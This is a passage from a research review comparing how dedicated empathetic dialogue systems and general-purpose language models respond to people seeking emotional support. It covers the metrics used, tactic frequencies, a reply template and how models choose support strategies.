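Here S is the dialogue model's own probability for the word in conversation c. L is the probability that a listener who saw the reply so far would guess that it answers the real message rather than a decoy, and α sets how much weight L gets. A reply that would suit any message doesn't help the listener tell the two apart, so the formula makes the model less likely to produce it. For a speaker whose neighbours had been shot, the formula changed the model's question from "Did you get a chance to talk to them?" to "Did they get caught?"

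Kim and colleagues tested the method on three dialogue models. With Facebook's chatbot Blender, the average EPITOME score rose from 0.28 to 0.38 for exploration and from 0.22 to 0.26 for interpretation. Since the scale runs from 0 to 2, an average of 0.38 means that at least 62% of the improved replies contained no exploration.

*CAB* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2023), the most recent of the four, is named after its components for cognition, affection and behaviour. For cognition, it searches ConceptNet for chains of links between the speaker's keywords and turns them into sentences such as "Home is related to heart." For affection, it estimates the emotions of both people in the conversation, because a good listener doesn't simply feel the same fear as the speaker. For behaviour, it chooses one of eight acts (agreeing, acknowledging, encouraging, consoling, sympathising, suggesting, questioning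 or wishing) and writes a reply that fits it.

CAB chose the act that matched the label on the crowdworker's reply 42% of the time and identified the speaker's emotion correctly 41% of the time. In one test conversation, the speaker had heard gunshots and thought someone nearby might have been hurt. Three other systems said they were glad the speaker was okay, while CAB replied, "That is a scary situation. I hope you are ok!"

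Such examples come from the systems' own developers. *Harnessing Large Language Models' Empathetic Response Generation Capabilities for Online Mental Health* (Loh and Raamkumar, 2023), the first comparison with general-purpose models, includes a less flattering one. The speaker, whose emotion word was "lonely", couldn't wait for their wife to come home because she had been in Germany for two months.

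| Source | Reply |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | A question about the date of her return |
| KEMP | "that is awesome! i hope you have a good time!" |
| Focused Empathy | "germany is a beautiful place" |
| CAB | "that is awesome! i am happy for you." |
| Crowdworker | "Wow, i bet you miss her so much", then a similar story about the listener's own family |
| GPT-3.5 | "Long-distance relationships can be tough and I'm sure you miss her a lot", then a question about coping |
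| GPT-4 | "It must be challenging at times", then questions about keeping in touch and celebrating her return |

KEMP and CAB probably reacted to the words "can't wait". Rashkin and colleagues found that "wait" is one of the three content words that speakers in EmpatheticDialogues use most when they are excited or looking forward to something. A system trained mainly on these conversations has been given many examples of congratulations following the phrase, but few of a lonely person using it.

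### GPT-3.5 as the judge of eight replies

Raamkumar and Loh compared replies to conversations in the EmpatheticDialogues test set from eight sources: the four dedicated systems, GPT-3.5, Vicuna as released, Vicuna finetuned on part of the dataset, and the crowdworkers from the original conversations. GPT-3.5 then labelled each reply yes or no for each of the five behaviour types and for whether it was judgemental or apathetic.

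GPT-3.5's own replies ranked first overall, followed by Vicuna's, the crowdworkers' and, last, the dedicated systems'. The language models also led on EPITOME's three mechanisms.

On the traditional measures the order was reversed.

| Source | Perplexity (lower is better) | BLEU | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused Empathy | 8.3 | 0.027 | 0.930 |
| KEMP | 9.2 | 0.027 | 0.947 |
| CAB | 9.2 | 0.027 | 0.898 |
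| Retrieval | 10.1 | 0.024 | 0.959 |
| Vicuna, finetuned | 39.4 | 0.012 | 0.768 |
| Vicuna, as released | 41.6 | 0.009 | 0.702 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.6 | 0.009 | 0.811 |
| Crowdworkers | – | – | 0.955 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For a reply of n words, y₁ to yₙ, in a conversation x, the usual definition is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

If a model gives every word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. Finetuning on EmpatheticDialogues raises the probability a model gives to the crowdworkers' replies, which lowers its perplexity. The three dedicated systems that write their own replies therefore did well on a measure of what they were trained to do. BLEU also rewards resemblance to the crowdworkers' replies. Neither measure depends on whether a reply consoles anyone, and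 Raamkumar and Loh point out that these measures contain no component for empathy.

The size of the perplexity gap is also only a rough guide, because perplexity depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. Li and colleagues reported a perplexity of 36.9 for KEMP on the same dataset, four times the figure in the table.

Distinct-1 is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The table averages it over single replies, so it mostly reflects their length. "Germany is a beautiful place" scores 1, the maximum, because it repeats no words, while a paragraph almost always repeats words like "you" and "to", which lowers its score.

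### Five language models and a different measure

In the study that included the lonely speaker, Loh and Raamkumar took the first message from each of 2,545 test conversations and collected replies from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a version of Vicuna, Google's PaLM 2 and a small open model called Falcon-7B-Instruct. They told each model that a user was confiding in it, and that it should listen with empathy and avoid seeming judgemental or apathetic. They finetuned GPT-3 on the EPITOME labels to make three classifiers, and used these instead of GPT-3.5 to detect each of the scheme's mechanisms in the replies. The table gives the percentage of replies with a weak or strong instance of each mechanism.

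| Source | Emotional reaction | Interpretation | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 68.2 | 60.9 | 36.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 58.5 | 21.7 | 53.2 |
| Falcon | 54.8 | 26.8 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4 | 41.1 | 82.2 | 26.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.9 | 62.3 | 20.5 |
| KEMP | 33.4 | 46.4 | 26.3 |
| CAB | 28.1 | 39.7 | 34.5 |
| Retrieval | 24.9 | 41.9 | 27.8 |
| Focused Empathy | 24.0 | 40.0 | 29.9 |
| Crowdworkers | 14.0 | 59.6 | 24.7 |

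The language models lead as a group only on emotional reaction, and GPT-3.5 is barely ahead of KEMP on that measure. On interpretation, the crowdworkers beat PaLM 2, Falcon and every dedicated system, and come close to GPT-3.5 and Vicuna. GPT-3.5 explores the speaker's situation less often than any other source in the table.

The models also differ from one another more than the dedicated systems do. GPT-4 nearly always showed some understanding but seldom asked for more, while PaLM 2 asked in over half of its replies, but the classifiers found little understanding in them. That finding may be wrong, because PaLM 2's reply to the lonely speaker began, "I can imagine how difficult it must be", which resembles EPITOME's example of a strong interpretation. The classifiers learned from the freelancers' labels, and Kumar and colleagues' experts disagreed with those labels, and with one another,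 about interpretation.

The retrieval model chose its replies from sentences that crowdworkers wrote, but its choices contained more emotional reactions than the crowdworkers' own replies (24.9% against 14.0%) and fewer interpretations (41.9% against 59.6%). A likely reason is that "I'm so sorry to hear that" is a safe pick because it suits thousands of conversations, while a remark about missing one's wife suits very few. The crowdworkers' stories about themselves may also have raised their interpretation score, since EPITOME counts an account of a similar experience as interpretation.

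Loh and Raamkumar then used odds ratios to check whether the differences depended on the speaker's emotion. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. For messages with ambiguous emotions, such as surprise, the odds that a language model's reply contained an emotional reaction were 2.96 times those for the baseline, which combined the crowdworkers and the retrieval model. For negative messages, where sympathy is most appropriate, the ratio was 3.01 times as large, or about 8.9. For positive messages, it was slightly smaller than for ambiguous ones, at about 2.6.

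Interpretation showed the opposite pattern. The models' odds relative to the baseline were about a third lower for negative messages than for ambiguous ones, and 50% higher for positive ones. For exploration, negative messages raised the relative odds by about a third. But the study did not find an overall difference between the language models and the baseline on either mechanism. For interpretation, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.29 to 3.56, which is compatible with the models being much worse or much better than the baseline.

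### ChatGPT against nine dedicated systems

In *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Empathetic Response Generation*, Qian, Zhang and Liu (2023) asked people to judge the replies, which neither of the other two studies did. They did not include the crowdworkers' replies. They tested GPT-3, a GPT-3.5 model and the model behind ChatGPT, each with zero, one and five example conversations. The prompt explained how EmpatheticDialogues was created and told the model to play the listener. They compared these models with nine systems trained on the dataset, including KEMP and BlenderBot, a small general chatbot that its developers had also finetuned for empathy.

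Three annotators rated replies to 100 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. For empathy, ChatGPT with five examples averaged 4.64 and BlenderBot 3.89. The other four systems they rated averaged between 2.83 and 3.08, with KEMP the lowest. When the annotators chose between two replies, they found ChatGPT's more empathic than KEMP's in 94.0% of comparisons and less empathic in 1.3%. The figures against BlenderBot were 74.7% and 7.7%.

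The samples make the reason fairly clear. One speaker was sad because the girl of their dreams seemed to like someone else, and another had found an old photo album and missed the 1990s. KEMP gave both the same answer: "I am sure you will do great!" Qian and colleagues' scores are consistent with this. They calculated Distinct-1 over all of a system's replies together, so reusing a stock sentence lowers the score. KEMP scored 0.66% and ChatGPT without examples scored 2.72%, whereas Raamkumar and Loh found the opposite order within single replies.

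People liked ChatGPT's replies far better than those of the dedicated systems, but not because it identified emotions more accurately. In one variant, the researchers had ChatGPT guess the speaker's emotion and situation before replying. Its guess matched the dataset's emotion word 39.2% of the time, compared with 38.9% for CASE, the best dedicated system on this measure. The task is partly unfair because "afraid" and "terrified" count as different answers, but it was equally unfair to both systems.

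When ChatGPT thought about the emotion before replying, the annotators found its replies more empathic than its ordinary ones in 59.3% of pairs and less empathic in 17.3%. But the BLEU score, which measures overlap with the crowdworkers' replies, fell from 1.86 to 1.37 on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding commonsense inferences to the prompt, an idea close to KEMP's, also made the replies more empathic to the annotators (41.7% against 24.3%) and lowered BLEU.

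The experiment with examples supports the explanation for the reversed order on BLEU. When given five example conversations, ChatGPT's BLEU rose from 1.86 to 2.65, and the GPT-3.5 model reached 3.26, ahead of the best dedicated system at 2.41. The examples cancelled an advantage that the dedicated systems had gained from thousands of conversations, presumably because much of that advantage came from writing briefly and in the crowdworkers' style. Qian and colleagues did not report perplexity because the models divide text into different vocabularies, so their values aren't comparable.

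### How well the ranking holds up

The most secure finding is that general-purpose models overtook the dedicated systems. GPT-3.5 may have favoured its own replies when it acted as judge, but human annotators who did not know which system had written each reply reached the same verdict by a wide margin. Ratings do depend on which other replies the annotators see. They gave KEMP 3.49 for empathy in its developers' own study, 3.26 in Gao and colleagues' study and 2.83 next to ChatGPT, and Qian and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had raised the annotators' standards. Putting eight replies into one prompt could have affected GPT-3.5's judgements in a similar way. Such contrasts can exaggerate a difference, but they are unlikely to produce a result as lopsided as 94% to 1%.

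The finding holds for replies as a whole but not for every behaviour. CAB explored the speaker's situation more often than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did, and all four dedicated systems showed more interpretation than PaLM 2 or Falcon, at least according to the classifiers.

GPT-3.5's first place among the language models is much less certain. It depends on GPT-3.5's evaluation of its own responses, and in the study with separate classifiers, GPT-3.5 had the lowest rate of emotional reactions among the five language models. The two studies used different versions of Vicuna and different measures, so they don't contradict each other outright, but the classifiers don't provide the independent support that a self-evaluation needs.

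The comparison with people has a different problem, because the people set a low standard. They were crowdworkers playing a listener in a short exchange. Loh and Raamkumar cite a study in which volunteers with high scores on a test of emotional skill rated a sample of these replies much less empathic than the dataset's original ratings had implied. Of the 2,545 opening messages, only 1,157 were about negative emotions and 1,040 were about positive ones, so many replies responded to good news. EPITOME's labels come from mental health forums, and classifiers trained on them may not recognise a reply such as "Congrats!" as warm.

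Yes/no judgements add to this difficulty because they don't measure quality. CASE's reply to the speaker with the unrequited love was "I am sure she will be fine." This sounds reassuring and could well earn a "yes" for consolation, but the speaker was the one who needed consoling. Longer replies also have more chances to earn each "yes". GPT-3.5's higher scores for language models than for people therefore mean that the models' replies contained more kinds of recognisable empathic behaviour, not necessarily that they were better.

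Loh and Raamkumar, like Qian and colleagues, told the models to respond to the speaker's feelings. The results of both studies therefore show what the models could do when asked, but not how often they would have consoled someone who mentioned a bad day while asking for help with a spreadsheet.

The comparison with people therefore shows only that the language models of 2023, when asked to, expressed sympathy more often than crowdworkers did in short, role-played conversations. None of the three studies included skilled human supporters. *CARE* (2026), which presents a tool that suggests replies to volunteer counsellors on a support line, describes general-purpose models as still prone to generic reassurance and directive advice, unlike trained counsellors.

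## Which behaviours do models use most, and how often do they repeat them?

Instruction-tuned models restate the seeker's message and validate the seeker's feelings in nearly every reply. Many replies also include advice, but few include a question when the model has only one turn. The most detailed counts come from the two tactic studies by Gueorguieva and colleagues.

### Rates of the ten tactics

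The first study used 101 Reddit posts about relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel, and mental health. The researchers hired 27 people with degrees in psychology or related fields through the freelancing site Upwork and told them to reply as a close friend of the person who posted. These writers produced 290 replies. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each wrote 101 replies in the role of a peer supporter, and human coders tagged all 593 replies.

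The second study used 1,000 posts from seven Reddit forums. The human reply to each post was its most upvoted comment of at least 100 words. Newer models from the same three families wrote 2,962 replies rather than 3,000, because Microsoft's content policy blocked 38 posts before GPT-4o could answer them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tagged this larger set.

The table shows the percentage of replies that use each tactic at least once, where Gueorguieva and colleagues give that figure in their text. The first four columns of figures are from the first study and the last four are from the second.

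| Tactic | Hired writers | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Reddit commenters | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 91.0 | 100 | 100 | 97.0 | – | 99.3 | 99.8 | 95.2 |
| Validation | – | 90.1 | 96.0 | 90.1 | – | 96.0 | 89.1 | 94.6 |
| Advice | 88.6 | 96.0 | 89.1 | 99.0 | – | 55.2 | 54.6 | 81.0 |
| Information | – | 94.1 | – | 88.1 | – | 58.1 | 19.6 | 48.0 |
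| Questioning | – | 5.9 | 10.9 | 0.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Assistance | – | 0 | 10.9 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| Self-disclosure | 17.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.2 | – | – | – |

A single model reply uses about as many different tactics as a human one. The hired writers averaged 5.5 per reply, and the models in the same study used 5.1 to 5.5. In the second study, the models used slightly more than the commenters (4.6 to 5.5 against 4.3). But models vary their tactics less than people do from one reply to the next, choosing much the same ones every time.

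The tactics also have almost the same frequency ranking in the models' replies as in the hired writers', with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. But the differences in frequency are larger for the models. A tactic that most of the writers used appears in nearly all model replies, while a less common one, such as self-disclosure, disappears. Gueorguieva and colleagues consider the lack of self-disclosure an understandable design choice, since people might find it deceptive for a model to claim personal experiences.

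The two human groups resemble each other much less, with a correlation of 0.37. The Reddit commenters paraphrased, validated and advised less than the hired writers, and over two thirds of them shared their own experience. People who answer strangers on a forum often do so because they have been through something similar, and the 100-word minimum may have favoured comments that tell a story. How much models differ from people therefore depends on which human group they are compared with.

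Models ask few questions partly because of the task. A supporter who can send only one reply can't use the answer to a question, so has good reason to go straight to comfort and advice. In the longer conversations that Zhan and colleagues studied, models asked questions in 25% to 34% of their messages, compared with 42% for people.

The rate of advice fell from 96% for GPT-4 Turbo in the first study to 55% for GPT-4o in the second. The models, the posts and the tagger had all changed, so the cause is unclear. The change in posts is a plausible cause, because the second set included posts from forums such as r/confessions and r/offmychest, where writers may want to unburden themselves rather than get a solution. The change in tagger is a less likely cause, because advice was one of the tactics it recognised best.

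When models give advice, they tend to give a lot of it. *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support for people facing verbal harassment, used GPT-4o to list every separate coping strategy in each reply. Model replies contained 5.6 strategies on average, compared with 1.3 in replies by human supporters, who included mental health professionals. The models' wording was also far more positive, averaging 77 on a standard word-counting program's scale of emotional tone, compared with 26 for non-experts and 27 for professionals.

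### How reliable the tags are

In the first study, three coders tagged the same 100 replies and agreed well about which tactics each sentence contained (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less about the order of the tactics. Turning one coder's sequence of tags into another's took an average of 3.68 insertions, deletions or substitutions, and the sequences averaged 10.6 tags. One of the coders then tagged the remaining replies alone.

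On the same replies, Claude's tags matched the human ones with an average F1 of 0.70. F1 was 0.91 for assistance and 0.84 for advice, but 0.59 for validation and 0.45 for reappraisal. These scores compare the tags piece by piece through the text, so starting or ending a phrase in the wrong place lowers the score. Such errors affect the percentages in the table less, because a reply needs only one correctly tagged phrase to count.

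Gueorguieva and colleagues dropped thanks ("I appreciate you trusting me"), terms of endearment, religious statements and expressions of solidarity from their list of tactics because these were rare even in human replies. The counts may therefore slightly understate how varied human replies are.

### The reply template

Models also tend to begin their replies in the same way. To describe this, Gueorguieva and colleagues gave each tactic a letter and treated a reply as a string of letters. X stands for emotional expression, P for paraphrasing, V for validation, A for advice, I for information, E for empowerment and R for reappraisal. They then wrote patterns in the notation of regular expressions, which programmers use to search text. The first pattern is

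`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

The symbol `^` marks the start of the reply, square brackets match any one letter inside them, `+` means "one or more" and `?` means "one or none". A matching reply may open with an emotional expression. It must then paraphrase or validate, may add another emotional expression or some empowerment, and must then offer advice, information or more paraphrasing.

For example, the pattern applies to an invented reply, with the sequence X P V P A I A V E A, to the person who failed a driving test.

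| Part of the pattern | Tags | Words in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| `X?` | X | "I'm so sorry" |
| `[PV]+` | P V P | "that you failed a third time." / "It's understandable to feel" / "left behind when your friends can drive." |
| `[XE]?` | none | – |
| `[AIP]+` | A I A | "Ask the examiner about your faults." / "Examiners keep a record of them." / "Then book a lesson on the worst two." |
| Added block: `[VXER]+` | V E | "Lots of people feel this way," / "and you've shown real persistence." |
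| Added block: `[AIP]+` | A | "Try again when you feel ready." |

The first pattern covers seven of the ten tags and stops at the second V because its last block doesn't include validation. Adding `[VXER]+` extends the match to nine tags, and adding another `[AIP]+` extends it to all ten. The full template repeats these two added blocks once more. A shorter reply still matches if it ends exactly where a shorter version of the template does.

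Two figures describe the fit: the percentage of replies that match the pattern and the average share of a matching reply that the pattern covers.

| Writer | Replies matching the first pattern (%) | Replies matching the full template (%) | Coverage of those replies by the full template (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired writers | 61.0 | 40.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 |
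| Qwen2.5 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| Reddit commenters | 11.7 | 6.4 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 71.9 | 68.9 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.9 | 82.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 81.1 |

The match rates of 83% to 90% in the first study are somewhat inflated, because the researchers developed the template on those same replies, using manual inspection and a computer search for patterns that did well on both figures. The second study's rates of 60% to 83% are a fairer test, because the researchers applied the same patterns to new replies without adjusting them. Qwen changed most between the studies, going from the highest match rate among the models to the lowest, so a newer version of a model does not necessarily follow the same patterns as the old one.

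The template constrains the order of tactics less than it may seem to. Each of the seven tactics belongs to exactly one of the two alternating blocks, so any sequence of them splits into alternating blocks of the right kind. Once a reply has matched the first pattern, it can fail the full template only by asking a question, offering personal help or sharing an experience before the template is complete. Models seldom do any of these, so few of their replies that match the first pattern fail the full template. For the hired writers, the share of replies that match falls from 61% for the first pattern to 40% for the full template.

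The models, then, share a standard opening and the absence of three tactics more than a fixed order from beginning to end. Most Reddit comments fail to match the models' template because of how they open. A comment that starts with "I went through this last year" cannot match, whatever follows. Only 6.4% of Reddit comments match the template, but commenters could have templates of their own, and Gueorguieva and colleagues do not report looking for them.

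The figure for the hired writers is uncertain for a different reason. The researchers removed the few replies that were obviously pasted from a chatbot but could not rule out others. If any remain, the true gap is wider than the table shows.

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support dialogue, reports a similar pattern using a different list of 15 counselling strategies. People combined validation, reframing and encouragement of the seeker's own abilities in varied ways, while the models mostly used reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. The two papers share an author, the psychologist Desmond Ong, so they are not fully independent.

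### Repetition from one message to the next

A standard opening would matter less if models used it once and then adapted. Zhan and colleagues examined this with a measure they call tactic stickiness, the probability that a tactic in one supporter message appears again in the next:

stickiness of tactic T = P(T in message t | T in message t − 1)

Suppose a supporter sends four messages and gives advice in the first, second and fourth. The first and second are each followed by another message from the supporter, but only the first is followed by one that contains advice, so the stickiness of advice is 0.5.

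Zhan and colleagues took their data on models from 322 conversations in which people sought emotional support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. Some came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Others came from *SENSE-7* (2025), a dataset of 695 conversations between general-purpose models and 109 information workers, who rated the models' empathy. Zhan and colleagues' data on people came from the 50 Lend an Ear conversations in the reliability study by Kumar and colleagues.

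| Supporter | Pairs of consecutive messages | Overlap in two-word sequences | Tactic stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 265 | 0.022 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1,066 | 0.100 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 228 | 0.089 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 | 103 | 0.119 | 0.50 |

The models repeated tactics about twice as often as people did and reused more of their exact wording. They repeated their most common tactics most often. Advice appeared in 64% to 89% of their messages and information in 63% to 80%.

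This comparison has two weaknesses. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, and the human and model conversations came from different sources. Someone who turns to ChatGPT may keep asking for advice, in which case giving it repeatedly is the right response. Zhan and colleagues describe the Lend an Ear conversations as human–human, but the seeker was a model instructed to act like someone who wants to feel heard.

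In another of their experiments, two small models from 2025, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, wrote a reply at each point in the same 50 conversations where a person had written one, which removes the difference in source. With a simple instruction to respond empathically, the models' stickiness was 0.51 and 0.57. The transcript always contained the human supporter's earlier messages, so neither model could see its own previous replies, and copying them is an unlikely explanation for these scores.

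A more likely explanation is that the models put more tactics into each message. If a tactic appears in a share p of messages, and each message is independent of the one before, its stickiness is p. A supporter who uses many tactics per message will therefore have a high stickiness even without any tendency to repeat them. The last column below shows the average number of tactics per message divided by ten, the number of tactics in the scheme, which gives a rough minimum for the stickiness expected by chance.

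| Supporter | Words per message | Tactics per message | Stickiness | Expected by chance, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | 1.97 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70 | 4.49 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75 | 4.65 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

All three supporters exceed the minimum by similar amounts, 0.06 to 0.10. In these conversations, the models' higher stickiness seems to come mainly from their longer messages, which contain more than twice as many tactics. A seeker may still find the messages repetitive, but not because the models fail to change tactics.

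For the older models, Zhan and colleagues provide a better check because they also calculated how often a tactic appears when it was absent from the previous message. Whether a tactic appeared in one message made little difference to whether people used it in the next, but a large difference for the models. This suggests that the models did persist with their tactics. But differences between conversations could explain part of the effect, if some users wanted advice in every message and others wanted none.

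This repetition is fairly easy to reduce. A prompt that listed the tactics already used and asked for different ones lowered Qwen3-4B's stickiness from 0.57 to 0.40, while the number of tactics per message hardly changed (4.65 to 4.54). The new score is below the minimum expected by chance, so the model was avoiding the listed tactics. Training can also reduce repetition.

The evidence that repetition puts people off is weak. In the 69 SENSE-7 conversations where users rated whether they would use the system again, higher stickiness was associated with lower willingness to do so (Spearman correlation −0.287, p = 0.017). Spearman correlations compare rankings and run from −1 to 1, so this relationship is fairly weak. It was the only significant result of eight tests, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for running that many, which requires a p-value below about 0.006.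 Stickiness also correlated negatively with success, engagement and having a positive interaction, but more weakly (−0.155 to −0.177).

The correlation can't show that repetition causes dissatisfaction, although Zhan and colleagues call it direct evidence that repetition has consequences. A user who gets an unhelpful reply may restate the same problem and get the same tactics again. In that case, the poor first reply would have led to both the dissatisfaction and the repetition.

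### Rates from a 2026 model and in longer conversations

The models in these studies are old, and newer ones may behave differently. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8,930 replies to 2,991 Reddit posts, all written by GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released in 2026. The model replied to each post once without a role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, judged which of nine behaviours each reply contained. A statistical analysis sorted the behaviours into three groups.

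| Group | Behaviours | Replies with each behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Treating feelings as understandable; calming; affirming the person's worth or competence | 80% to 93% |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation; explaining or normalising the reaction; gently questioning a moral judgement | 68% to 85% |
| Endorse | Agreeing with the person's account of causes; agreeing with their judgement of others; intensifying the emotion | 19% to 40% |

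Validation is still common in a 2026 model, at 80% or more. Based on the ranges, replies contained more than five of the nine behaviours on average, which fits the earlier finding that models combine many moves in one message. The judges' scores agreed substantially with the average scores of two clinically trained raters (kappas of 0.63 to 0.72).

The scheme separates treating a feeling as understandable ("It makes sense that you feel hurt") from taking the person's side against someone else ("He had no right to do that"). The ten-tactic codebook can merge the two. For example, it counts "You're not overreacting" as validation, although that sentence does some of both. Chi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 soothed far more often than it endorsed, so a high rate of validation does not necessarily mean an equally high rate of agreement.

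Rates can be quite different in a longer conversation labelled with another scheme. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) cut Reddit posts into fragments of about 23 words and sent them to a model one at a time. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from the same family as the Llama model in the first tactic study, and labelled its 3,170 replies with a scheme from research on social support. Advice appeared in 58.9% of replies, validation in 55.7%, encouragement in 34.3% and "empathy", which here means identifying the seeker's feelings, in 32.1%.

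The larger Llama 3.1 validated in 96% of its single replies. Some of the difference may come from the model's size or from the short fragments, which give a model less to respond to. Limiting each reply to three labels also lowers the rates. The rates Star and colleagues report add up to about 2.4 labels per reply, so many replies must have reached the limit.

Validation is also hard to label consistently. Two human coders barely agreed on which replies contained it (a kappa of 0.16), and the model that labelled the full set applied the label more often than either of them. Advice was much easier to label. A difference between 56% and 96% for validation may therefore reflect differences between coders as much as differences between models.

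### Are models weak at reflecting feelings?

*What Makes an LLM Response Read as Empathic?* seems to contradict the near-universal rates of paraphrasing and validation. The study scored replies from five instruction-tuned models on specificity, emotional reflection, choice of emotional words, and diversity. Emotional reflection, defined as explicitly acknowledging and mirroring feelings, scored lowest, while the other three scores were close to their maximum.

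Different definitions probably explain much of the disagreement. Under the ten-tactic scheme, "You said you just left your job" is paraphrasing and "That's hard" is validation. A reply with only these two sentences counts towards both rates, but it would presumably score low on emotional reflection because it names no feeling. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* explains the "jingle fallacy", psychologists' term for assuming that two different things are the same because they share a name. Readers could easily make this mistake with "mirroring", which has several possible meanings in text.

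The results from Llama-3.1-8B fit this explanation. When Star and colleagues labelled the identification of feelings separately, it was much less common than validation. The results from GPT-5.6 are harder to explain this way, because Chi and colleagues define emotional validation as naming the person's feelings as understandable, and they found it in at least 80% of replies. Newer or larger models may name feelings more often.

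Counting replies that contain any paraphrasing can also give very different results from scoring its quality. In the tactic study, nearly all replies from the larger Qwen3 model contained a paraphrase. On the Lend an Ear scale from 1 to 5, Zhan and colleagues' judge gave the Qwen3 models 2.50 and 3.20 for demonstrating understanding through paraphrasing. A reply can contain a paraphrase without scoring high, but confirming that this explains the difference would require applying both methods to the same replies.

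The high diversity score may also be consistent with the reply template. If the measure is based on vocabulary, a model can score high by varying its words while still opening each reply with a paraphrase and some validation.

*What Makes an LLM Response Read as Empathic?* also reports trying to correct the weakness with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Training that targeted reflection raised the combined score on the four measures, but human raters did not reliably prefer the new replies to the old ones. The original models may already have reflected feelings enough for these raters, or the measure may not have captured what they cared about.

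## Do models fit the behaviour to the person and the moment?

Counting how often a model gives advice or validates doesn't show whether it does so at a good time. A suggestion can help a seeker who has explained the whole problem but annoy one who has just started explaining it. Models from 2023 and 2024 often offered comfort and advice before asking enough questions. Newer models can write a better next reply in a conversation than people do, but there is less evidence on how they handle angry seekers or different groups of seekers.

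### Matching a human supporter's strategy

In 2024, Kang and colleagues tested timing by cutting off ESConv conversations partway through and asking a model to choose one of the eight support strategies and write a reply that fit it. They gave the model the conversation so far and the seeker's answers to a survey about their problem and emotion. They counted the choice as correct if the human supporter had used the same strategy at that point.

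They scored the choices in three ways. Proficiency is the F1 score for each strategy, averaged over all eight. Preference shows which strategies a model favours when it departs from the human choice. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rank players from the results of their matches. Here, strategy i "beats" strategy j whenever the model picks i where the human used j, and the probability of this is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). To find the preference scores, Kang and colleagues set every p to 1 and then updated them repeatedly:

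pᵢ ← [Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)] / [Σⱼ wⱼᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)]

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times the model chose i when the human used j. They scaled the final scores to average 1, so a score above 1 marks a favoured strategy. The third measure, preference bias, is the standard deviation of the eight scores:

B = √(Σ (pᵢ − 1)² / 8)

B is 0 if the model favours no strategy over another and 2.65 if one strategy gets the entire preference score. The table shows each strategy's share of choices, and the last column gives the preference scores for ChatGPT, here a version of GPT-3.5.

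| Strategy | Human supporters (%) | GPT-4 (%) | ChatGPT (%) | Llama 2 70B (%) | ChatGPT's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 16.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 19.6 | 0.12 |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | 7.4 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 0.27 |
| Reflection of feelings | 12.0 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 11.0 | 1.48 |
| Self-disclosure | 12.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 0.14 |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 17.9 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 | 4.49 |
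| Providing suggestions | 16.1 | 20.7 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 0.61 |
| Information | 11.9 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 0.59 |
| Others | 5.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 0.29 |

For ChatGPT, the squared distances from 1 add up to 15.3, and 12.2 of that comes from affirmation and reassurance alone. Dividing the sum by eight and taking the square root gives a bias of 1.38.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT chose reassurance in at least 60% of cases and a question in 1.4%. Most of the eight models in the study did worst in the exploration stage, where human supporters ask the most questions. In sample replies from that stage, all the models except the Llama 2 family tended to express empathy before learning enough about the problem.

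GPT-4 chose the same support strategy as the human 22.1% of the time, ChatGPT 20.5% and Llama 2 70B 17.5%, compared with 12.6% for random choice. These figures understate how well the models choose, because ESConv records what one crowdworker did and a different strategy might have worked just as well. The models also had to name a single strategy, although a typical model reply combines several.

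A low bias doesn't prove good judgement either, so the measure is only informative alongside proficiency. By the same formula, a supporter who picked among the eight strategies at random would have a bias of about 0.47, the same as Llama 2 70B.

### Can a model correct its own bias?

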